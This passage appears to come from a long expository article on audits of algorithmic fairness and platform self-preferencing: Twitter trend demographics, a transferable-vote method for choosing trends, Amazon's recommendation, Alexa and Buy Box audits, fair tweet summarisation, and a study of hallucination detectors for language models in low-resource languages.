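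Some pictures do not show the user at all. In *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures* (2017), Jung, An and colleagues submitted 10,309 Twitter pictures to Face++, which detected a face in only 35%. They checked 2,402 pictures with a single detected face by hand and judged that 2,039 could reasonably have shown the account holder. The others included celebrities, superheroes and groups of people. Jung, An and colleagues also tested age estimates in *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (2018), where Face++ chose the correct one of seven age bands for 41% of a small set of Twitter users. The trends study had an easier task, with only four bands. But the young outnumber the middle-aged by more than six to one in its baseline, so misjudging the ages of even a modest share of young users would put many of them in the middle-aged group.

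Chance alone can also put a small group below the threshold, which Chakraborty and colleagues do not discuss. Black women are 7.1% of the baseline. If their ages are distributed like everyone else's, those aged 40 to 64 are about 0.7% of it. A simple calculation shows that half of all random samples of 100 users would include none of this smaller group and so fall below the threshold. Even with 1,000 promoters, a random sample would fall below it about a third of the time. For women as a whole, that would happen in only about 2% of random samples of 100.

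So a very small group will look badly under-represented even if its members promote trends as often as everyone else. But chance does not obviously explain the order of the groups. By the same estimate, middle-aged black men are about 0.6% of the baseline, and they should miss the threshold slightly more often than the women. The women may therefore have come last because of a real difference in who promotes trends, but the cause could also be a different mix of ages among black men and women, or errors by Face++. Comparing each trend with random samples of the same size would help settle this, but the paper contains no such comparison.

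### Different interests or unequal voice

Many of the lopsided trends are about things that one group likes. The users who promoted #BacheloretteFinale, about a television show, were mostly women, and those who promoted #playstationmeeting were mostly men. Asian users dominated the promotion of #QueenHwasaDay, about a South Korean singer. Nobody would expect the promoters of these topics to match the country's demographics, and the mismatch seems harmless.

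Counting the trends in which a group is under-represented can even make a fair list look unfair. Suppose that black users posted only on their own topics, and that exactly 13.7% of all trends were theirs. They would have their full share of the list, yet they would be under-represented in the other 86% of trends. The smaller a group is, the more trends it would be under-represented in, which is a second reason for caution about the result for middle-aged black women. The same reasoning makes the result for women as a whole more convincing. Women are the larger group, so separate interests alone would leave them under-represented less often than men, but the researchers found that they were under-represented more often.

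A demographic skew among a topic's promoters is more concerning when an event affects everyone. After a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas in July 2016, during a protest against police killings of black men, #PoliceLivesMatter and #BlackSkinIsNotACrime both trended. White users made up 74% of the first hashtag's promoters and 39% of the second's. If only one of these hashtags had trended, readers would have gotten a different impression of public opinion. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore argue that people should be able to see who promoted a trend.

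They describe #AmericaWasNeverGreat as a trend promoted by middle-aged black people, but they mean only that black and middle-aged users were more common among its promoters than in the baseline. Of the promoters, 63% were white and 59% were between 20 and 39. Some of their examples also seem to rest on very few classified promoters, since all the percentages for #BlackLivesMatter are multiples of one fourteenth, and all those for #ImWithHer, Hillary Clinton's campaign slogan, are multiples of one ninth.

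The study also cannot show that Twitter's algorithm put any group at a disadvantage, because it covers only topics that did trend. Women may have promoted fewer hashtags, or Twitter may have passed over more of the ones they promoted. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on topics that did not trend.

### Trends as an election

The follow-up paper, *Equality of Voice* (Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, 2018), proposes a different way of choosing trends. Gummadi and Ganguly were co-authors, but Ghosh was not. The paper, which appeared at a conference on fairness in January 2019, treats any list of the top K items, such as ten trending topics or a newspaper's most-read stories, as the result of an election that the site repeats every few minutes or every day. Users vote for a hashtag by posting it.

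Judged as an election, the existing system is poor. In Twitter data from July 2017, only 0.052% of some 15 million US users voted in an average 15-minute round, and about 65% of those voted more than once. Votes were typically split among at least 3,000 hashtags, so most trends had the support of less than 0.001% of users. These participation figures are too low because the team saw only 1% of tweets and must have missed most of the people posting in any 15 minutes. Even so, a small and very active group can push a topic onto the list.

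The authors propose the *single transferable vote*, which Ireland and other countries use to elect their parliaments. Each voter ranks the candidates. To win one of K seats, a candidate needs a quota of ⌊n/(K+1)⌋ + 1 votes, where n is the number of voters and the brackets mean rounding down. If a candidate reaches the quota, the surplus votes move to those voters' next choices. If nobody does, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and all of those votes move to the voters' next choices. This continues until K candidates have won.

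In the paper's example, 100 voters choose two of five items, so the quota is 34. Items A and B are about one subject, C and D are about another, and E is an extreme item that 22 voters rank first and the other 78 rank last.

| Item | First choices | B drops out | A's surplus moves | C drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 39, wins | 34 | 34 |
| B | 9 | – | – | – |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| D | 19 | 19 | 24 | 44, wins |
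| E | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Counting only first choices would have elected A and E, because C and D split the votes of people interested in their subject. Transfers bring those votes together, so each subject gets one place.

More generally, if K trends are chosen, the rule guarantees q places to any group that makes up at least q/(K+1) of the voters, with a small rounding allowance, and whose members all rank the same q or more items above all others. With ten trends, one place requires about 9% of users. Black users could therefore secure a place if they agreed on their favourites, but black women, at 7%, would need allies, and the guarantee does not help a group as small as middle-aged black women. The guarantee can also conflict with the researchers' other aim of keeping out items that most people dislike, because an extreme topic would win a place with the firm support of 9% of users,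 however much the rest hated it.

### Guessing how silent users would vote

Users would not rank thousands of hashtags every 15 minutes, so the team inferred their rankings. As in the work on information diets, they relied on experts identified through Twitter Lists, this time to infer users' interests as well as the subjects of hashtags. For each user, the software ranked hashtags by how well their subjects matched the user's interests, and put any hashtag the user had posted at the top. This method also gave a vote to users who had posted nothing.

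To check the inferred rankings, ten volunteers ranked ten hashtags in each of 15 rounds. The inferred rankings had an average correlation of 0.70 with theirs on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order. The authors report 0.32 for random orderings, which is odd because these should average zero. Ten people is also a small sample for testing a method meant to cast votes on behalf of millions.

For the main test, Chakraborty and colleagues inferred how 300,000 users, 2% of those in their data, would rank the 1,000 hashtags whose use had jumped most in each round. They compared the hashtags chosen by the transferable vote with Twitter's real trends and with the results of simpler voting rules. The transferable vote gave more than 70% of users at least one of their ten favourite hashtags, while Twitter's trends did so for fewer than half. The transferable vote also selected almost no hashtags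 that users ranked in their bottom tenth, whereas a simple count of all posts chose hashtags that 25% of users, on average, ranked that low.

These two results are partly circular, because the same inferred rankings were used to choose the winners and to judge them. A plain count of everyone's inferred first choices also satisfied more than 70% of users, so most of that gain seems to come from including silent users and little from the vote transfers.

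The demographic results are better evidence, since they depend on who posted each hashtag. Under almost every other method, women were under-represented in more than 40% of the chosen hashtags and men in only about 15%. With the transferable vote, the two figures were nearly equal, and black and Asian users were under-represented less often too. The method had no information about gender or race. Representation improved because hashtags posted mostly by one group ranked low for most users, so part of the improvement probably came from dropping topics that only one group cared about. It is debatable whether that gives minorities more of a voice or less.

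The team repeated the test on reading data from *Adresseavisen*, a Norwegian newspaper, inferring preferences from how long people spent on each story. The results for user satisfaction and disliked items were similar, so the approach is not limited to Twitter.

The voting method takes a lot of computation, though. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with n·m·(m − K), where n is the number of users, m the number of candidates and K the number of topics selected. For 300,000 users and 1,000 hashtags, that is about 300 billion steps per list, although faster versions exist. The authors used a sample of users because Twitter restricted how much data they could request. They defend sampling as an old democratic idea with precedents in ancient Athens. They also concede that elections at fixed intervals suit trends badly, since topics can surge at any moment. A platform would also have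 to keep a profile of the interests of everyone whose vote it counts, including people who have chosen to say nothing.

### The public tools

Making trends transparent was a simpler remedy, and the group had already built a website that let anyone look up the gender, race and age of the people who had promoted a US trend. Like Cognos, the service ended because of Twitter's data restrictions, according to a notice on MPI-SWS's *Who-Makes-Trends* page. So did MPI-SWS's *Search-Political-Bias-of-Users*, the tool that accompanied the work on political search. All three depended on data that the platform could withdraw at any time, which is one reason some later audits have relied on data that users request about themselves.

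## What students and coauthors did next: marketplaces, summaries and language models

Abhisek Dash used the group's Twitter methods to study Amazon, where visibility affects what people buy and which sellers can make a living. Dash completed a doctorate at IIT Kharagpur in 2023 under Ghosh and Animesh Mukherjee, then joined Gummadi's group at MPI-SWS as a postdoctoral researcher. Ghosh, Mukherjee, Gummadi and Chakraborty co-wrote all four Amazon audits described here.

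### A marketplace that sells its own products

Amazon competes with millions of independent sellers on a website it runs. A US senator remarked that a platform cannot be both an umpire and a player. Amazon sells goods itself, makes *private label* products under brands such as AmazonBasics and Solimo, stores and delivers other sellers' goods for a fee, and sells advertising space. It therefore has a financial reason to steer shoppers towards its own products, and it controls the software that determines what they see.

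*When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) examined the related products that Amazon's Indian site recommended on each product page. One list, "Customers who viewed this item also viewed", reflected shoppers' browsing, and the researchers call its recommendations *organic*. The other, "Sponsored products related to this item", consisted of advertisements. A program started from one product, saved both lists, visited every new product in them, and repeated this until it found no new products. It collected 5,352 batteries, 17 of them Amazon's, and 10,775 backpacks, about 1.5% of them Amazon's.

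The team turned the lists into two networks of the same products. In each network, an arrow runs from one product to another if the first product's page recommends the second, so the number of arrows pointing at a product is the number of pages that recommend it. The organic network serves as the baseline, as input bias does in the search study.

| Average number of pages recommending a product | Organic | Sponsored |
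|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

Part of the gap arises because most of the other batteries, 4,357 of 5,335, never appeared in a sponsored list. A later paper, *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), compares only the batteries that did. Amazon's still had the larger increase, from 46 organic recommendations to 553 sponsored ones (twelvefold), compared with 13 to 46 (three-and-a-half-fold) for the others.

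A recommendation on a bestseller's page is worth more than one on a page that nobody visits. To allow for this, Dash and colleagues adapted PageRank to an imaginary shopper. At each step, the shopper follows a recommendation with probability 0.85 or jumps to another product with probability 0.15, favouring products with many ratings. Amazon displayed recommendations in groups of seven, so the shopper also favours the earlier groups. A recommendation in group t has the weight

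w = p(1 − p)^(t − 1)

with p = 0.5, which gives 0.5 for the first group, 0.25 for the second and so on. A product's *exposure* is the share of steps that the shopper spends on its page in the long run.

Amazon's brands received nearly 25% of all battery exposure in the sponsored network, 160% more than in the organic network, where their share must have been about 10%. Duracell gained 43% and Panasonic lost about 35%. In the backpack category, Amazon's share of sponsored exposure was 5.5%.

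Because Amazon's products might have been better, the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for a product's rating and popularity, its seller's ratings, and whether Amazon handled the delivery. Converted from the logarithmic scale, their estimates imply that an Amazon battery's expected number of organic recommendations was 2.6 times that of a comparable battery, and its expected number of sponsored ones about 15 times. For backpacks, the factors were 0.8 for organic recommendations and 2.1 for sponsored ones.

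These results show that Amazon's products dominated the advertising space, but not how they got that space. Outsiders cannot see whether Amazon bid against other sellers or reserved places for itself. In 2019, before the study, Amazon told the US Congress that it allocates space according to "what customers will find most helpful", and that it forgoes advertising fees when it promotes its own brands. The baseline is also imperfect. Advertisements bring visits, and visits shape the organic lists, so earlier advertising may already have raised Amazon's organic figures. If so, the comparison understates the total effect of the advertisements. The team chose both categories because Amazon had a strong presence in them, so the figures may not hold for the whole site.

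### One product in the cart

When a shopper asks Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to buy something, it describes a single product and adds it to the cart. For *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022), the researchers played 1,000 spoken requests to an Echo speaker and typed each query into Amazon's Indian website at the same moment from the same account. Alexa chose something other than the website's top result in 68% of cases.

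To measure how much exposure this takes from the other products, they gave Alexa's choice an exposure of 1 and a product at rank r on the website an exposure of 0.65^(r − 1), because about 35% of shoppers click the first result. If Alexa picks the product at rank 3, its exposure on the website would have been 0.42, so the difference is 0.58. The average difference was 0.52.

Alexa described 251 of the products it chose as "a top result". Most of the 100 people surveyed took this to mean the first result, but only 19% of those products were ranked first. Strictly, a top result need not be the first, but 66 of the 251 were not even on the first page of results. For 30 queries on which Alexa and the website disagreed, participants preferred the website's top product in 73% of their judgments. Most participants were men in their twenties. The main findings do not show that Alexa favoured Amazon's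 own goods.

### Advertisements above the results

Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Sponsored is the New Organic*, ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. Nearly 30% of the results were advertisements, and at least one advertisement appeared above the first organic result in about 85% of searches. To judge how relevant these top advertisements were, the researchers looked for the same products in the organic results. About half of these products were not in the first three pages.

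Nearly half of the top advertisements were for products with more than 1,000 ratings, although Amazon presents advertising as a way for little-known products to be seen. The median product in the data had between 8 and 57 ratings, depending on the country.

In the searches that the team repeated over four weeks, the top advertisements cost more on average than the same number of top organic results in 71% to 81% of cases, depending on the country. The advertised and organic products had similar customer ratings. The paper also reports that the advertisements were at least 50% more expensive in more than half of cases, but the published percentages add up only if they leave out searches in which the advertisements were not more expensive. The advertisements were at least 50% more expensive in about 45% of all searches in this set with an advertisement on top.

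### Who gets the sale

Amazon often has several sellers for the same product and picks one of them for the *Buy Box*, the panel with the purchase buttons. More than 80% of sales go through this panel. For *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 75,000 competitions for the Buy Box in the same four countries. Amazon, or in India the companies it partly owned, won over 80% of the competitions it entered.

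Amazon has maintained that the Buy Box reflects what customers prefer. To test this, the researchers showed 200 people competing offers for 60 products. The participants chose Amazon's offer 31% of the time, while the Buy Box had featured it about 80% of the time. The gap is probably smaller across the whole site, because the team drew these products from cases where Amazon had won the Buy Box without offering the lowest price.

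The study also found that Amazon calculates sellers' ratings differently depending on who delivers their orders. If a customer complains about a late delivery that Amazon handled, Amazon can strike out the review so that it no longer counts. Among sellers whose orders Amazon stores and ships, it had struck out more than half of all reviews with three stars or fewer. When Indian participants saw ratings that included the struck-out reviews, the share choosing companies Amazon partly owned fell from 54% to 29%. It is reasonable not to blame a seller for Amazon's late delivery, but sellers who use another courier get no such relief, so shoppers are comparing ratings that measure different things.

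### What an audit can prove in law

The computer scientists worked on the antitrust paper with two legal scholars, Jens Frankenreiter and Stefan Bechtold. Dash and colleagues explain that neither US nor European competition law outright bans a company from favouring its own products. Courts weigh the harm to competition against benefits such as lower prices.

An audit can document a pattern across thousands of pages, and adding a survey can show that a platform's choices differ from what people say they want. This does not establish a motive, because a design that benefits Amazon may also suit its customers. There is often no neutral design to compare with. For instance, listing a seller's total number of ratings favours large sellers, but shoppers may reasonably see it as a sign of reliability. Years of using Amazon may also have shaped people's preferences, so surveys are not a sure guide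 to what they would want without its influence. The paper therefore does not say whether Amazon broke any law.

Audits should matter more under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which took full effect in 2024. The Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and does not accept the defence that the benefits outweigh the harm. But the paper warns that detailed rules about page design could do more harm than good, and recommends writing rules so that software can check compliance.

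*Sponsored is the New Organic*, written without the legal scholars, goes further and argues that placing advertisements among and above search results may count as disguised advertising under Indian guidelines from 2023. Amazon labels the advertisements "Sponsored", but the paper cites a survey in which almost half of shoppers could not tell them from other results. The US Federal Trade Commission had also objected to Amazon's search advertising in a September 2023 lawsuit.

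### Data that users request

All these audits relied on data that outsiders could collect from Amazon's pages and devices. Dash now leads a project to build an observatory from data that users obtain from companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can donate it to researchers.

The method works only if the copies are accurate. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested the copies supplied by TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Gummadi and Mukherjee were coauthors, but Ghosh was not. The team ran automated accounts for a month, logged everything the accounts did, and compared the logs with the platforms' data. TikTok's copies were complete and correct, while Instagram's and YouTube's had gaps. YouTube supplied a user's entire viewing history, TikTok about six months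 and Instagram at most two weeks. To study what Instagram showed people before an election, a researcher would therefore need those people to request their data repeatedly. None of the three platforms properly explained why it collected each kind of data, how long it kept it and who else received it.

### Fairness in summaries

Before studying Amazon's private labels, Dash worked with Ghosh and Chakraborty on software that summarises thousands of tweets by selecting a few of them. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) point out that such a selection can leave out a group of authors, much as a list of trends can. In one of their datasets, about the allergy drug Claritin, women reported serious side effects such as heart palpitations and men did not. A summary with too few tweets by women could omit these warnings.

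The paper considers several notions of fairness, including equal numbers from each group and numbers in proportion to the input. A looser version of the second is the 80% rule, here in its hiring version, which compares selection rates. The Claritin data contained 2,505 tweets by women and 1,532 by men. An algorithm called LexRank selected 34 and 16 of them:

- Women: 34 / 2,505 = 1.36%
- Men: 16 / 1,532 = 1.04%
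- Ratio: 1.04 / 1.36 = 0.77

The ratio is below 0.8, so men are under-represented. If one tweet by a woman were replaced with one by a man, the ratio would be 0.84 and the summary would pass.

With such a small margin, chance can again explain a failure, as it could with trends. A random selection of 50 of these tweets would fail the rule for one sex or the other about 46% of the time. Four of the eight algorithms failed on the Claritin data, which is no worse than random selection. The evidence from 488 tweets about the #MeToo movement is stronger, since seven of the eight failed, five of them by under-representing women. Dash and colleagues also developed algorithms that select informative tweets while guaranteeing each group a set share. Their summaries were comparable in quality to those from existing methods by the usual measure, word overlap with summaries made by people.

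*Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers can tell fair summaries from unfair ones. It used summaries of 15 tweets with known mixes, from entirely one-sided to balanced. The study began with six people, who judged how fair each summary was without knowing who had written the tweets. Readers could tell the difference, but their reasons depended on the subject. Sometimes their judgments matched the balance between groups of authors, and sometimes they depended more on whether the summary covered the range of opinions. A quota for authors does not guarantee that range, because people in the same group can disagree. The readers had been asked to assess fairness, so the study does not show that they would look for it unprompted.

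### From Twitter to language models

Chakraborty moved from MPI-SWS to IIT Delhi and later returned to IIT Kharagpur. He has worked on some projects with Ghosh, such as the Amazon audits, and on others without him, such as "Equality of Voice". Dash and colleagues note that in 2018 other researchers applied Kulshrestha's measure of search bias, previously used on Twitter, to the partisanship of Google's results.

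Zafar turned to software that makes decisions about people. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to train classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. The method limits how unfair the boundary between the categories is to groups such as women or black people. The designer can choose how strict the limit is, and accuracy often falls only slightly. Gummadi was a coauthor, but Ghosh was not.

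Zafar, now at Ruhr University Bochum, and Ghosh have since worked together on language models. These models sometimes state falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*, and make more errors in languages with little training text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tools that detect hallucinations also perform worse in these languages. Debtanu Datta, a doctoral student of Ghosh's, did part of the research in Bochum.

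The team asked four Llama and Mistral models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three sets of questions covered geographical facts, such as the capital of a region, and two were multiple-choice tests in science and the humanities, which were not available in Urdu. The team counted any answer that did not match the reference answer as a hallucination. One kind of hallucination detector was a small neural network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. Two others relied on asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agreed.

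They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer, so a score of 50% is no better than chance. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to 28% in Bengali, while the score of a detector that used internal activity fell only from 79% to 74%. Datta and colleagues suggest that judging whether an answer is right is easier than composing one from a large vocabulary.

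The advantage was much smaller on the multiple-choice tests. In science, accuracy fell by 19 points in Bengali and the detector's score fell by 14. Guessing would score 25% on the questions and 50% on the detection task, so the detector's score had less room to fall. After adjusting for that, the two declines are about equal. The detectors also need training examples in the language they are tested on. One trained only on English scored about 52% on Urdu questions about capitals, hardly better than guessing, but training on all five languages recovered most of the loss.

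Much of Ghosh's other recent work concerns Indian law. It began in 2017 with software that finds key phrases in court documents and measures how similar two cases are. Ghosh and colleagues have since built tools to summarise judgments and to identify which statutes apply to a set of facts. They have also trained a language model on Indian legal text, and the model has been downloaded 1.8 million times. A dataset from March 2026 uses questions from people without legal training, who rarely describe a problem in the terms a court would use. A student who completed a doctorate with Ghosh that month, on identifying statutes, has joined MPI-SWS as a postdoctoral researcher.
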